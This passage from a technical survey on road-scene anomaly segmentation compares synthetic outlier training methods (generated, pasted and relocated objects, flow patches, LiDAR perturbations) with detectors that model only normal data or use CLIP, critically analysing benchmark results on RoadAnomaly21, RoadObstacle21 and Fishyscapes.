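| RbA, generated, same classes | 78.9 / 3.3 | 89.4 / 5.0 | 98.4 / 0.04 |
| RbA, generated, street classes | 76.7 / 5.4 | 90.5 / 4.4 | 98.4 / 0.04 |

Replacing pasted objects with generated ones of the same classes raised AP by 8 to 11 points and lowered FPR95 for all three detectors on the real obstacles of Fishyscapes LostAndFound. RPL's gain may only make up for a weak baseline. Its AP with pasted objects was 58.4% in this comparison but 70.6% in the original RPL paper, slightly higher than its AP with generated objects of the same classes. Mask2Anomaly also started about five points below its published AP. RbA started at its published level, so its eight-point gain is the clearest evidence that generated objects help.

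The comparison does not show which difference from pasting matters, because POC changes the objects' edges, lighting, size and position at once. It also puts nearly every object on the road, where the LostAndFound obstacles are. Lis and colleagues improved obstacle detection with ordinary cut-outs just by placing them on the road at the right scale. De Jorge and colleagues tested how realistic road placement looks to people, but not how it affects a detector.

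Training on generated objects instead of pasted ones raised AP on Fishyscapes Static from 89.6% to 95.1% for RPL and from 72.2% to 77.6% for RbA. The test objects in this set are pasted, so if the detectors relied on the marks of pasting, training on pasted objects should have worked better. Recognising cut edges therefore cannot be the main source of success on this set for these two detectors.

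On RoadAnomaly21, all three detectors lost AP when generated objects replaced pasted ones of the same COCO classes. RPL lost ten points, and its FPR95 rose from 18.1% to 46.8%. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the set's strong domain shift limits the benefit of more realistic training objects, but they did not test this explanation. A limited benefit could explain the lack of a gain but not a large loss. The explanation also fits poorly with their results on the older Road Anomaly set, which also consists of web photographs. There, generated objects raised RPL's AP from 59.2% to 64.2% and lowered its FPR95 from 27.1% to 21.4%.

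The test images may be part of the explanation. *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) labels the same POC results as validation scores. The public validation set of RoadAnomaly21 has only ten images, so one or two difficult photographs could move the score by several points.

The generated objects are realistic enough to teach some networks new classes. De Jorge and colleagues generated six kinds of animal in Cityscapes scenes, trained networks to name them and tested the networks on real animal photographs from Pascal VOC. The Segmenter network reached an mIoU of 92.4%, against 94.8% after training on Pascal's own photographs. DeepLabv3+ reached only 30.4%, against 80.6%. DeepLabv3+ also transferred badly to Pascal's vehicles and people after training on real Cityscapes scenes, so its weakness is not specific to generated images. The benefit of more realistic training objects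 therefore probably also depends on the network.

### The same objects in three kinds of scene

POC can also help measure how hard unknown objects are to detect, separately from the effect of an unfamiliar street. De Jorge and colleagues generated the same 25 kinds of object in test images from Cityscapes, IDD (streets in India) and ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night). They also generated known objects, such as cars and people, so that a detector could not score well just by flagging everything synthetic. The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent for detectors trained on COCO classes.

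| Detector and training objects | Cityscapes | India | Bad weather and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly, pasted | 93.9 / 0.5 | 85.5 / 1.0 | 72.8 / 6.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly, generated | 94.7 / 0.4 | 89.1 / 1.3 | 72.0 / 8.4 |
| RPL, pasted | 88.4 / 0.7 | 78.7 / 1.8 | 65.4 / 2.6 |
| RPL, generated | 94.3 / 0.4 | 90.0 / 0.7 | 81.2 / 1.3 |

Every detector did worse as the scenes became less like Cityscapes, because the anomaly scores of normal pixels rose in unfamiliar scenes. Unknown pixels kept very high scores in every set. In one example, Mask2Anomaly gave the night sky an especially high score, and in another it highlighted an unusual car on an Indian street.

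The control is good but not perfect, because the generator draws a new object each time and matches it to the light, so a dog at night differs from a dog at noon. This difference probably matters little here, since the scores of unknown pixels stayed high.

RPL's results in bad weather are further evidence against domain shift as the explanation for its worse result on RoadAnomaly21. Training on generated objects raised its AP by 16 points in scenes that de Jorge and colleagues class as strongly shifted. However, POC also generated the test objects, which favours a detector trained on POC images.

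De Jorge and colleagues conclude that a test of anomaly detection should avoid domain shift, because developers will deploy a vehicle in places that its training data represent well. That is a reasonable argument for leaving Indian streets out of the test for a car sold only in Germany. It is less convincing for leaving out fog and darkness, which also occur on familiar streets.

### Generating the whole scene

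Gao and colleagues want the detector to handle unfamiliar surroundings as well as unfamiliar objects. They paste only the outline of an ADE20K object into a Cityscapes label map. Stable Diffusion then renders the entire scene from that map, using ControlNet, an addition that makes it follow a given layout. The prompt names one of 100 cities, a type of weather, and day or night. The object has no cut edge because the generator draws it together with the rest of the scene. The known objects also look new but keep their labels, so training can teach the detector that a snowy road is still road.

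The generator often fails on objects that rarely appear in streets. It may leave them out or draw a familiar object instead. Gao and colleagues therefore discard an image if the Segment Anything Model finds an outline that overlaps too little with the intended one, or if a segmentation network is too confident that the new object belongs to a known class. During training, they also ignore the 20% of pixels with the highest classification loss in generated images, because those pixels may not match their labels.

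In one experiment, they used the same mask-based network and changed only how they generated the images. The results are for Road Anomaly.

| Training images | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| POC objects in the original scenes | 83.7 | 10.3 |
| POC objects in some images, new surroundings in others | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| New surroundings first, then an inpainted object | 89.1 | 8.2 |
| Object and surroundings generated together | 90.2 | 7.5 |

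Adding varied surroundings raised AP by four points, more than the two later refinements combined. So for web photographs, having ordinary things look different from Cityscapes seems to matter more than fitting the unknown object neatly into its scene. RPL had benefited similarly from the kitchens and meadows in COCO images.

The benefit of better images depends on the training method. When Gao and colleagues trained the unmodified Mask2Anomaly on their images, its AP on Road Anomaly rose from 79.7% to 85.5%, but its FPR95 worsened from 13.5% to 22.4%. Their own training method reached an FPR95 of 7.5% with the same images. That method compares pixels, pushing unknown pixels to score higher than known ones and keeping each known pixel in a generated scene close to the matching pixel in the original.

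*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also generates both weather and objects. Its program renders street layouts in six weather and lighting conditions. A second network chooses boxes on the drivable area, with larger boxes closer to the car, and Stable Diffusion fills them with objects of 93 types. Training four detectors on the resulting 10,230 images raised AP in 14 of 16 comparisons. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, gains ranged from 3.1 points for RbA to 5.6 for UNO.

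When Liu and colleagues removed the perspective-aware boxes, they measured only how closely the generated images resembled real ones, not the effect on detection. They did test how the variety of weather and scenes affects detection. On RoadAnomaly21, clear city scenes alone raised RPL's AP from 88.5% to 89.8%, and an equally large set with all weather and scene types raised it to 91.1%. Differences of this size could be due to chance, and the study reports no repeated runs.

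RPL now has results on RoadAnomaly21 with training data from three generators. The *ClimaOoD* scores also appear to be for the ten validation images, because their baseline matches RPL's validation score rather than its 83.5% on the hidden test images. The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Source of generated images | RPL with its usual images | RPL with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| POC, COCO classes | 78.3 / 18.1 | 68.0 / 46.8 |
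| Gao and colleagues | 88.6 / 7.2 | 83.5 / 23.9 |
| ClimaOoD | 88.5 / 7.2 | 91.1 / 6.0 |

Gao and colleagues attribute RPL's drop in performance to its training method. The frozen network's predictions, which RPL copies on normal pixels, are unreliable in generated snow or fog. RPL's energy loss also does not directly keep the scores of known pixels low, and its added module may be too limited to learn more complex patterns. The first reason cannot explain the drop with POC, which leaves most of each Cityscapes scene unchanged. The other two could, but they would also apply to *ClimaOoD*, where RPL improved. The cause remains unclear because there were few test images and no repeated runs.

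### Patches from a jointly trained generator

A developer can also generate outliers without choosing any object classes. Delić and colleagues did this in their 2023 work on StreetHazards with a normalising flow, a generative network that turns random noise into an image patch. Because every step of the network is reversible, it can also compute the exact probability density of any patch.

The flow trains together with the detector. The program cuts a square of 16 to 216 pixels a side from a street scene and pastes in a patch that the flow has generated. The flow then minimises

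$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}=-\ln p_{\psi}(\text{original crop})+\beta\,\text{JSD}\big(P(y\mid x'),\,\mathcal{U}\big),$$

where $p_\psi$ is the flow's density and $x'$ is the scene with the generated patch. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the network's class probabilities on the patch are from the even distribution $\mathcal U$. The first term makes patches look like real street scenes. The second favours patches that the network cannot assign to any known class. Together they should produce patches at the border of the familiar data, where a detector most needs examples.

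In a second version, Delić and colleagues dropped the JSD term and trained the flow with the detector's own outlier and energy losses. The table compares both versions with pasted ADE20K objects on a small real-time network. All figures are percentages.

| Detector and training outliers | AP | FPR95 | Open-set mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseHybrid, pasted objects | 23.8 | 18.8 | 37.6 |
| DenseHybrid, flow patches, JSD term | 16.6 | 21.8 | 35.7 |
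| DenseHybrid, flow patches, detector's losses | 16.7 | 19.3 | 37.9 |
| Outlier probability only, pasted objects | 22.5 | 31.3 | 32.8 |
| Outlier probability only, flow patches | 3.8 | 69.1 | 9.8 |

DenseHybrid's AP was lower with flow patches, but its FPR95 and open-set mIoU hardly changed in the better version. After training on flow patches, the outlier classifier on its own was almost useless on the test objects, probably because it had learned to recognise the patches themselves. DenseHybrid's density estimate compensated for much of this weakness, which fits the earlier finding that density contributes most of its performance.

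The flow patches are textured rectangles, not objects, and StreetHazards is simulated, so these results give little evidence of how the patches would compare with diffusion-generated objects on real roads.

### LARAD: familiar objects in the wrong place

Diffusion models and flows both produce things that look unlike anything in the training data. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that this teaches detectors to look for unusual texture. A traffic cone or trash bin is ordinary at the roadside but a hazard in the lane, even though its texture is the same in both places.

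They therefore build training images from Cityscapes alone. A program takes background objects, such as those labelled "static", from the annotated scenes and puts them at random positions on the road. People then remove images with floating objects or wrong perspective. The resulting set, Logic-6K, has just over 6,000 images. Lis and colleagues had also moved objects within Cityscapes, but mainly people and vehicles.

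To find misplaced objects, LARAD also adds a small trainable branch to a frozen segmentation network with DINOv2 features. The branch first links neighbouring image patches, so that each carries information about its surroundings. A separate set of queries then processes only the patches whose highest class score is below 0.9.

On Road Anomaly, the detector had an AP of 89.4% when trained on COCO objects and 92.1% when KITTI-AR, a second set of road anomalies, was added. Adding Logic-6K raised it to 94.1%. Mu and colleagues interpret this last gain as a shift from texture to context, but the experiment does not show that. Road Anomaly consists largely of animals, rocks and other things that look unfamiliar, and 6,000 extra training images might help for other reasons. A direct test would show the detector the same cone on the pavement and in the lane, and check that only the cone in the lane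 gets a high score.

Other results suggest that texture still matters. LARAD wrongly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains, which Mu and colleagues attribute to texture and layout absent from training. Moving objects within Cityscapes removes differences between cameras, but a detector could still use the cut edge as a shortcut.

LARAD reached an AP of 96.6% on the hidden RoadAnomaly21 test images, the highest of the detectors compared. Its AP of 90.6% on RoadObstacle21 was lower than that of several earlier detectors. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, it had an AP of 77.8% and an FPR95 of 11.6%. Mu and colleagues say the detector's reliance on layout makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. This is a serious limitation, because the method is meant to find misplaced objects such as a small object alone on the road.

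### Synthetic outliers for object detectors

A segmentation network gives every pixel of an unknown object, such as a crate, some anomaly score. An object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object it recognises, may produce no output for the crate, because it learns to ignore unknown objects when training treats everything without a label as background.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, train detectors to draw boxes around generated outliers. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got a list of 90, from alligators to vacuum cleaners. Stable Diffusion then draws these objects either onto free road or in place of a known object such as a car. Grounding DINO checks each result, with three possible outcomes:

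- If it finds the requested object, its box replaces the original one and gets the label "unknown".
- If Stable Diffusion has drawn another car instead, the program restores the original picture and keeps the label "car".
- If it finds nothing, the program deletes the box.

The detector then trains on the images, with one extra class for all unknown objects. The main training set has 10,702 street scenes with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 generated ones.

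The table shows results on the OoDIS benchmark. AP here is the standard measure for boxes, averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so it is not comparable with the pixel scores above. The baseline detector searches for objects named in text prompts and has had no outlier training.

| Detector | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts, no outlier training | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
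| DINO-DETR with ResNet-50, outlier training | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| DINO-DETR with Swin-L, outlier training | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| Grounding DINO, outlier training | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

A better control is the same kind of detector trained on the original scenes, with every box it draws counted as a detection of an unknown object. With ResNet-50, this control found 29% of the LostAndFound objects and made 3,932 false detections, while the detector with outlier training found 65% and made 2,565. On RoadAnomaly21, the control found slightly more objects than the outlier-trained detector (61% compared with 57%) but made more than five times as many false detections. Even after outlier training, the detector made about as many false detections as correct ones on RoadObstacle21 and twice as many on LostAndFound.

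Accurate labels mattered far more than the number of outliers. Correcting the boxes raised AP on RoadObstacle21 from 1.3% to 46.9%. Of the 9,952 cars that Stable Diffusion was meant to replace, 1,307 were still cars after editing, and restoring these raised AP for the car class from 51.0% to 54.7%. Keeping generated outliers in only a quarter of the edited images lowered AP on RoadObstacle21 from 48.7% to 46.4% and made no difference on RoadAnomaly21.

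Twenty of the 90 object types also occur in the test sets, which could have inflated the results. When Ilyas and colleagues removed these types from the training data, DINO-DETR lost at most 1.5 points. Grounding DINO lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but it lost 4.1 when they instead removed 20 types that do not occur in the test sets. The overlap therefore explains little of the results, and Grounding DINO benefits somewhat from a variety of object types.

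Longer training made the detector worse at finding unknown objects but better at finding known ones. Between the first and fourth epochs, AP on LostAndFound fell from 36.1% to 27.5%, while AP on the known classes rose from about 34% to 41%. One possible reason for the drop is that the detector gradually fits features peculiar to generated objects. At the chosen stopping point, outlier training lowered AP on the known classes by two points, mostly in classes that are both rare and often replaced, such as bicycles and trailers.

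The study shows that outlier training works for object detectors. It doesn't show that this training requires a diffusion model, because it includes no detector trained on pasted objects.

### LiDAR and scenes beyond the road

A LiDAR scan is a cloud of points without colour or fine texture, so inserted objects don't bring in mismatched lighting or camera noise. A detector can still recognise an inserted object by its points, because a real object returns fewer laser pulses the farther away it is and hides whatever stands behind it. When Xu and colleagues insert shapes from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, they match the spacing of the points to that of objects already in the scene and account for what blocks the view.

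*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a simpler method, Point Raise, which makes artificial outliers by perturbing the points of an existing scan, so it needs no object library. The detector learns from the difference in energy between "negative" and "positive" class logits. This loss improves on fixed energy margins, but both losses used the same artificial outliers, so the comparison does not show whether perturbed points are better or worse training material than inserted shapes.

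The two LiDAR methods were also tested on different objects. Xu and colleagues tested mainly on unusual vehicles, while the relative energy work used STU, a dataset made for finding unexpected objects in driving scans. Comparing their scores therefore cannot show which kind of synthetic outlier works better.

Generated objects are easy to add to camera images of other settings, because POC needs only a text prompt for the place and another for the object. De Jorge and colleagues show a sea turtle, a polar bear and an inflatable flamingo drawn into scenes without roads. They measured anomaly detection only in street scenes, so these examples don't show whether a robot trained on such images would notice a real obstacle.

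## How much outlier training adds on real-road benchmarks

The most direct evidence of how much outlier training adds comes from detectors trained both with and without outliers. Papers on anomaly detection often introduce a new network together with a new way of training on outliers, so a higher score alone does not show how much the outliers contributed.

### The same detector with and without outliers

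RbA flags pixels that fit none of the known classes. The survey by Shoeb and colleagues reports its results on RoadObstacle21 with and without outlier training. Outlier training raises AP from 87.9% to 95.1% and lowers FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%. The drop in FPR95 matters more than the gain in AP. At the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, RbA correctly flags about 1,140 of every million image pixels. Without outlier training, it also flags about 13,000 road pixels, so only 8% of the flagged pixels belong to an obstacle. With outlier training, it flags about 310 road pixels, and the share rises to 78%.

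Outlier training may not account for all of this. Mu and colleagues list the outlier-trained RbA at an AP of 91.8% and an FPR95 of 0.50% on the same hidden test. RbA's developers trained some versions on both Vistas and Cityscapes, some of them with a larger backbone, and found that the extra street scenes noticeably improved anomaly detection. If the survey's figures come from such a version, outlier training alone would have added about four points of AP, but it would still have cut FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.50%, raising the share of alarms that are correct from 8% to 37%.

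On Fishyscapes Static, AP rises from 59.1% to 75.5%, according to figures collected by Yan and Elger (2026) in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*. The gains are smaller on Fishyscapes LostAndFound (ten points) and Road Anomaly (seven points). Static's test objects are pasted in, which may explain part of the difference, but RbA does even better on Static after training on generated objects, which suggests that pasting is not the main reason.

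Shoeb and colleagues ran a second comparison themselves, using a network with DINOv2 features and an mIoU of 83%. They computed anomaly scores from the largest logit and from softmax entropy, then trained the network to produce high entropy on COCO outliers. Each cell below gives AP, FPR95 and mean component F1 in per cent.

| Score on the DINOv2 network | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|
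| Largest logit | 42.7 / 4.3 / 21.9 | 60.2 / 12.9 / 41.3 |
| Softmax entropy | 42.7 / 4.3 / 15.0 | 36.9 / 14.9 / 30.4 |
| Entropy after outlier training | 81.5 / 1.0 / 38.9 | 85.4 / 1.2 / 58.8 |

Outlier training raised the AP of entropy by 39 points on RoadObstacle21 and 49 on LostAndFound-NoKnown, and lowered mIoU by about two points. Part of the gain on LostAndFound-NoKnown comes from starting with a weak score. The gain is 25 points when compared with the largest logit, which also needs no outliers. Without outlier training, the two scores have the same AP on RoadObstacle21, which is odd given how much they differ on LostAndFound-NoKnown and may be a copying error.

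Changing the network made much less difference to entropy training. The original version, which uses DeepLabv3+ and a filter for false alarms, scores 77.9% AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown, 7.5 points below the DINOv2 version. On RoadObstacle21, the survey lists the original at 85.1%, but its developers had earlier reported 76.0%, so the DINOv2 version's 81.5% is not clearly better or worse. Other methods depend more on the network. PEBAL, for example, gained 48 points on Road Anomaly when Nayal, Shoeb and Güney moved it to DINOv2.

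### Why entropy gains so much

Shoeb and colleagues explain the effect by dividing a model's uncertainty into two parts. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights, $D$ for the training data and $Y$ for the class of a pixel in image $x$. Then

$$H[Y\mid x,D]=I[Y;\theta\mid x,D]+\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[Y\mid x,\theta]\big].$$

The left side is the entropy of the prediction averaged over all the networks that fit the training data. The first term on the right measures how much those networks disagree, and the second is the average entropy of their individual predictions.

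Suppose two equally good networks classify a crate. One gives 99% road and 1% car, and the other gives the reverse. Their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, but each network's own entropy is only 0.06. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement, which a developer running only one network cannot measure. Outlier training teaches each network to spread its probability over the classes when the input is a crate. This moves the uncertainty into each network's own entropy, which the developer can measure.

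Without outlier training, the survey's ensemble of several networks is poor at finding unknown objects. Its AP is 1.1% on RoadObstacle21 and 2.9% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, well below the 15.7% and 30.1% from the top softmax probability of a single network. By the account above, the ensemble should do well because it can measure the disagreement directly. But networks trained on the same street scenes may make the same confident mistakes, in which case they would not disagree about the crate.

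### Rankings on two sets of road obstacles

The next table combines the survey's results with newer ones that Mu and colleagues list. It gives AP, FPR95 and mean component F1 in per cent. The RoadObstacle21 scores come from a hidden test set. The LostAndFound labels are public, and Chan and colleagues warn that methods can therefore overfit to the available anomalies. DaCUP learns to reconstruct normal road and flags whatever it reconstructs badly.

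| Detector | Outlier data in training | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | generated scenes and objects | 95.3 / 0.07 / – | – |
| RbA | pasted objects | 95.1 / 0.08 / 57.4 | 79.3 / 22.6 / 59.3 |
| UEM | pasted objects | 94.4 / 0.10 / 43.3 | 81.0 / 1.5 / 46.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | pasted objects | 93.2 / 0.20 / 68.2 | – |
| UNO | pasted objects | 93.2 / 0.16 / 77.7 | – |
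| EAM | pasted objects | 92.9 / 0.52 / 75.6 | – |
| Segment-level detector | labelled real obstacles | 92.0 / 0.20 / 78.4 | 83.7 / 100 / 72.6 |
| LARAD | pasted and relocated objects | 90.6 / 0.07 / – | – |
| PixOOD | none | 88.9 / 0.30 / 50.8 | 85.1 / 4.5 / 44.4 |
| RbA without outliers | none | 87.9 / 3.33 / 50.4 | – |
| DenseHybrid | pasted objects | 87.1 / 0.24 / 50.7 | 78.7 / 2.1 / 52.3 |
| Entropy training, DeepLabv3+ | whole COCO images | 85.1 / 0.75 / 48.5 | 77.9 / 9.7 / 49.9 |
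| DaCUP | none | 81.5 / 1.13 / 46.0 | 81.4 / 7.4 / 51.1 |
| Top softmax probability | none | 15.7 / 16.6 / 6.3 | 30.1 / 33.2 / 10.3 |
| PEBAL | pasted objects | 5.0 / 12.7 / 5.5 | – |

Every detector in the table with an AP above 90% on RoadObstacle21 learned from synthetic outliers or real labelled obstacles. But outlier data doesn't guarantee a high score, since PEBAL trained on it and came last. Mu and colleagues also list OoDDINO, with an AP of 94.5% and the lowest FPR95 of all, 0.05%. OoDDINO uses large general-purpose networks to refine the anomaly scores of a pixel-based detector, so how much it depends on outliers may vary with that detector.

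PixOOD uses no outliers and has the highest AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown in the survey's ranking. The entropy-trained DINOv2 network, which Shoeb and colleagues list separately, has about the same AP (85.4% compared with 85.1%), and its FPR95 is about a quarter of PixOOD's. The small domain shift also helps, because a good model of normal Cityscapes road transfers easily to LostAndFound.

Shoeb and colleagues point out that because both tests score only the road area, they require little more than separating road from everything else. This favours detectors such as DaCUP, which need to model only the appearance of road.

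The detectors rank differently on component F1. UEM has an AP of 94.4% on RoadObstacle21 but a lower F1 than PixOOD, and RbA's F1 is twenty points below UNO's. The detectors with the highest F1 scores classify whole regions, but all of them also used outliers or labelled obstacles, so it is hard to tell from the ranking how much outliers help to find complete objects. In the direct comparison, RbA's F1 rose by seven points.

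### PixOOD: modelling only normal pixels

In *PixOOD*, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) object to outlier training on principle. They argue that choosing stand-ins for the unknown means assuming what form anomalies may take, which contradicts the meaning of "anomaly". They also want one method that works on roads, at sea and in factories. Pasted COCO objects would be little help in factories, where an anomaly may be a scratch or a missing part.

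PixOOD starts from frozen DINOv2 features, which describe each small patch of the image by 1,024 numbers. Parts of the same object can look very different, as a car's wheel and windscreen do, so PixOOD represents each class by a limited set of feature vectors instead of a single average. Vojíř and colleagues call these vectors etalons. The procedure for finding them resembles K-means clustering, but a patch can belong partly to several etalons, and the program restarts any etalon that ends up unused.

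A small network trained on the known classes also gives each patch a logit for every class. For a given class, PixOOD then represents the patch as a point $z$ with two coordinates, the class logit and the distance to the nearest etalon of that class. A normal road patch has a high road logit and a short distance to a road etalon. A crate should differ in at least one of these coordinates.

Vojíř and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the points from the training images. For unknown objects they have no data, so they assume a very broad normal distribution centred at zero. They then compute the ratio

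$$r(z)=\frac{p(z\mid\text{normal})}{p(z\mid\text{unknown})},$$

which is low for strange patches. This is a likelihood ratio, like UEM's, but UEM learns its outlier side from pasted objects. In two dimensions a broad guess is reasonable, whereas it would be very hard to make one for 1,024.

A patch's final anomaly score is the share of normal training data with a higher ratio than the patch. A score of 0.99 means that only 1% of normal patches look at least as strange, so a developer who accepts false alarms on 1% of normal patches can set the threshold at 0.99. Most other detectors need labelled obstacles to choose a threshold. Shoeb and colleagues criticise the benchmark for hiding this problem, because it computes component scores at the threshold that works best on the test labels. PixOOD's calibration holds only for images like those in the training set, so a snowy road could produce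 far more false alarms than planned.

A developer can use one such model per class or a single model for all classes. For obstacle detection, the road model alone may be enough, since anything unlike road gets a high score. The model for all classes uses the largest logit and the distance to the nearest etalon of any class. Vojíř and colleagues found that it works better when every class counts as normal.

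### PixOOD's uneven results

PixOOD's scores on full street scenes are hard to reconcile. Mu and colleagues list an AP of 96.4% and an FPR95 of 4.3% on Road Anomaly, but 68.9% and 54.3% on RoadAnomaly21, which grew out of the same collection. They also list an AP of 93.6% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, which is higher than the 85.1% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, even though Fishyscapes scores the whole scene and that should be harder than scoring only the road.

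The figures may come from different versions or settings. After publishing the conference version, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024) improved its results by fixing a bug. They added the single model for all classes only in the journal version. If the RoadAnomaly21 entry predates these changes, it understates the current method's performance. The Road Anomaly and Fishyscapes scores might also cover only part of the image.

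A third possibility is that PixOOD flags unfamiliar things that the benchmark does not count. Vojíř and colleagues show that it marks power cables, which are not among the Cityscapes classes but are not labeled as anomalies in standard benchmarks either. Such an alarm is correct under the strict definition, but it can lower the score. Pasted objects are nearly always compact things such as animals or furniture, so some of the benefit of outlier training may come from teaching the detector which kinds of unfamiliar thing the benchmark counts.

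*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still trains on stand-in outliers, but it models uncertainty explicitly because the features of these outliers differ from those of real unknown objects.

### Nearest neighbours, diffusion and clusters

A simpler way to use normal data is to store features from training images and measure how far a new pixel's features are from the closest stored ones. A large distance suggests that the pixel is unlike anything in the training set. cDNP does this with features from trained segmentation networks, and needs neither outliers nor further training. PixOOD applies the same principle to self-supervised features, which are learned without labels, but measures the distance to the nearest of a few representatives, called etalons, instead of searching a large store.

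DOoD replaces the stored features with a small diffusion model trained on normal features. At test time, the model's estimate of the noise in a pixel's features gives the anomaly score. It also uses no outliers, but it needs training.

Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, used neither a feature store nor a trained detector. They grouped the features that InternImage, a large convolutional network already adapted to Cityscapes, produced for each test image into five clusters. A cluster counts as unknown if more than 30% of its pixels have a largest logit below 1.5. The larger version of the network reached an AP of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6% on Road Anomaly, compared with 85.6% and 9.8% for cDNP.

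Five clusters are probably too few for road debris. A distant crate would share a cluster with the road around it, and its few uncertain pixels would fall far short of 30%. The tests included no dataset of small road obstacles. The paper also labels PEBAL and SynBoost as training-free, although both need training and PEBAL uses pasted objects, so its separation of training-free methods from the rest of the ranking is unreliable.

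The same paper compares detectors on ADE-OoD, a set built from general photographs, not just street scenes. DOoD had an AP of 63.0% and an FPR95 of 36.5%, while cDNP had an AP of 62.4% and an FPR95 of 39.2%. RbA had a slightly higher AP of 66.8% but an FPR95 of 82.4%, and Mask2Anomaly had an AP of 18.2%. Detectors that model normal features seem to keep working better outside street scenes, although these results do not separate the effect of outlier training from that of the network.

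### Comparing image regions with words

CLIP is a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. A detector can use it to check whether a region matches a broader concept of "road" or "tree" than the detector could learn from the Cityscapes photographs. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VL-Anomaly, which adds this check to Mask2Anomaly to reduce false alarms on ordinary sky and vegetation.

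For each known class, VL-Anomaly combines the class name with 16 learned vectors that take the place of words in a prompt, and CLIP turns the result into a text vector $t_k$. Training then pulls the feature vector $v_i$ of every pixel towards the text vector of its correct class $y_i$ and away from the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(v_i,t_{y_i})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\text{sim}(v_i,t_k)/\tau}}.$$

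Here sim is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss separates the classes. A second loss of the same form aligns the mask queries. The anomaly score is

$$s=1-\max_k\big(0.7\,S_{\text{conf}}^{(k)}+0.2\,S_{\text{text}}^{(k)}+0.1\,S_{\text{img}}^{(k)}\big),$$

where the three terms are the segmentation network's confidence in class $k$, the similarity between local features and the class text, and CLIP's similarity between the whole image and that text.

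He and colleagues fine-tune VL-Anomaly on outliers made from COCO, following Mask2Anomaly. Its reported gains over Mask2Anomaly seem to come from comparing scores on different images. He and colleagues had labels only for the validation images, but the Mask2Anomaly scores they report on three of the sets match those listed by Mu and colleagues, which include scores on the hidden RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 tests. The table adds Mask2Anomaly's results on validation images, taken from Yan and Elger for Fishyscapes and from de Jorge and colleagues for the other two sets. Cells give AP and FPR95 in per cent.

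| Test set | Mask2Anomaly, as listed by He and colleagues | Mask2Anomaly, validation images | VL-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 46.0 / 4.4 | 69.4 / 9.5 | 69.5 / 8.4 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 90.4 / 1.9 | 95.2 / 0.8 | 90.7 / 2.3 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 88.7 / 14.6 | 94.7 / 3.3 | 95.1 / 3.5 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 93.3 / 0.2 | 94.8 / 0.4 | 91.0 / 0.6 |

VL-Anomaly's apparent gain of 23.5 points over Mask2Anomaly on Fishyscapes LostAndFound disappears when both are compared on validation images. VL-Anomaly is about level with Mask2Anomaly on two sets and behind on the other two. Its language alignment may still remove about as many false alarms as Mask2Anomaly's hand-made filter does. He and colleagues trained VL-Anomaly without that filter, and Rai and colleagues had measured an FPR95 of 24.1% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound without it.

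In the ablation, a simple projection onto hand-written prompts gave an AP of 60.1%, the full alignment module 64.0%, and learned prompts 69.7%. Adding the whole-image similarity left AP almost unchanged at 69.5%, lowered FPR95 from 9.2% to 8.4%, and reduced the speed from 7.9 to 6.7 images per second. The small effect makes sense, because this term has the same value at every pixel and cannot locate an object.

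### Detectors built without further training

Yan and Elger use CLIP without any fine-tuning. They start from Maskomaly, which turns the output of an already trained Mask2Former into an anomaly map. Maskomaly lowers the anomaly score wherever Mask2Former confidently assigns a mask to a known class, and raises it wherever one of four particular queries responds.

Yan and Elger also take the mask of the query that usually covers the road, fill in its outline, and treat any gap inside as a possible obstacle. CLIP then compares each gap with 19 prompts such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If any prompt gets a probability above 80%, the program treats the gap as a known object. Otherwise, it gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.99.

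On the Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation images, this raised Maskomaly's AP from 17.2% to 67.4%. Adding prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised it to 75.0%, probably because CLIP's probabilities add up to one over the prompts it receives. If the prompts name only known classes, CLIP has to divide all of a crate's probability among those classes, as in ordinary segmentation.

The 75.0% AP is higher than that of any outlier-trained detector in Yan and Elger's comparison, but UEM reached 79.0% on the same images. RPL's AP was lower, at 70.6%, but its FPR95 was 2.5%, compared with 11.2% for Yan and Elger's detector. On the 30 RoadObstacle21 validation images, the new steps raised Maskomaly's AP from 88.5% to 93.2% and cut its FPR95 from 2.8% to 0.4%. On the ten RoadAnomaly21 validation images, AP fell from 94.1% to 92.8%. None of these scores comes from a hidden test set.

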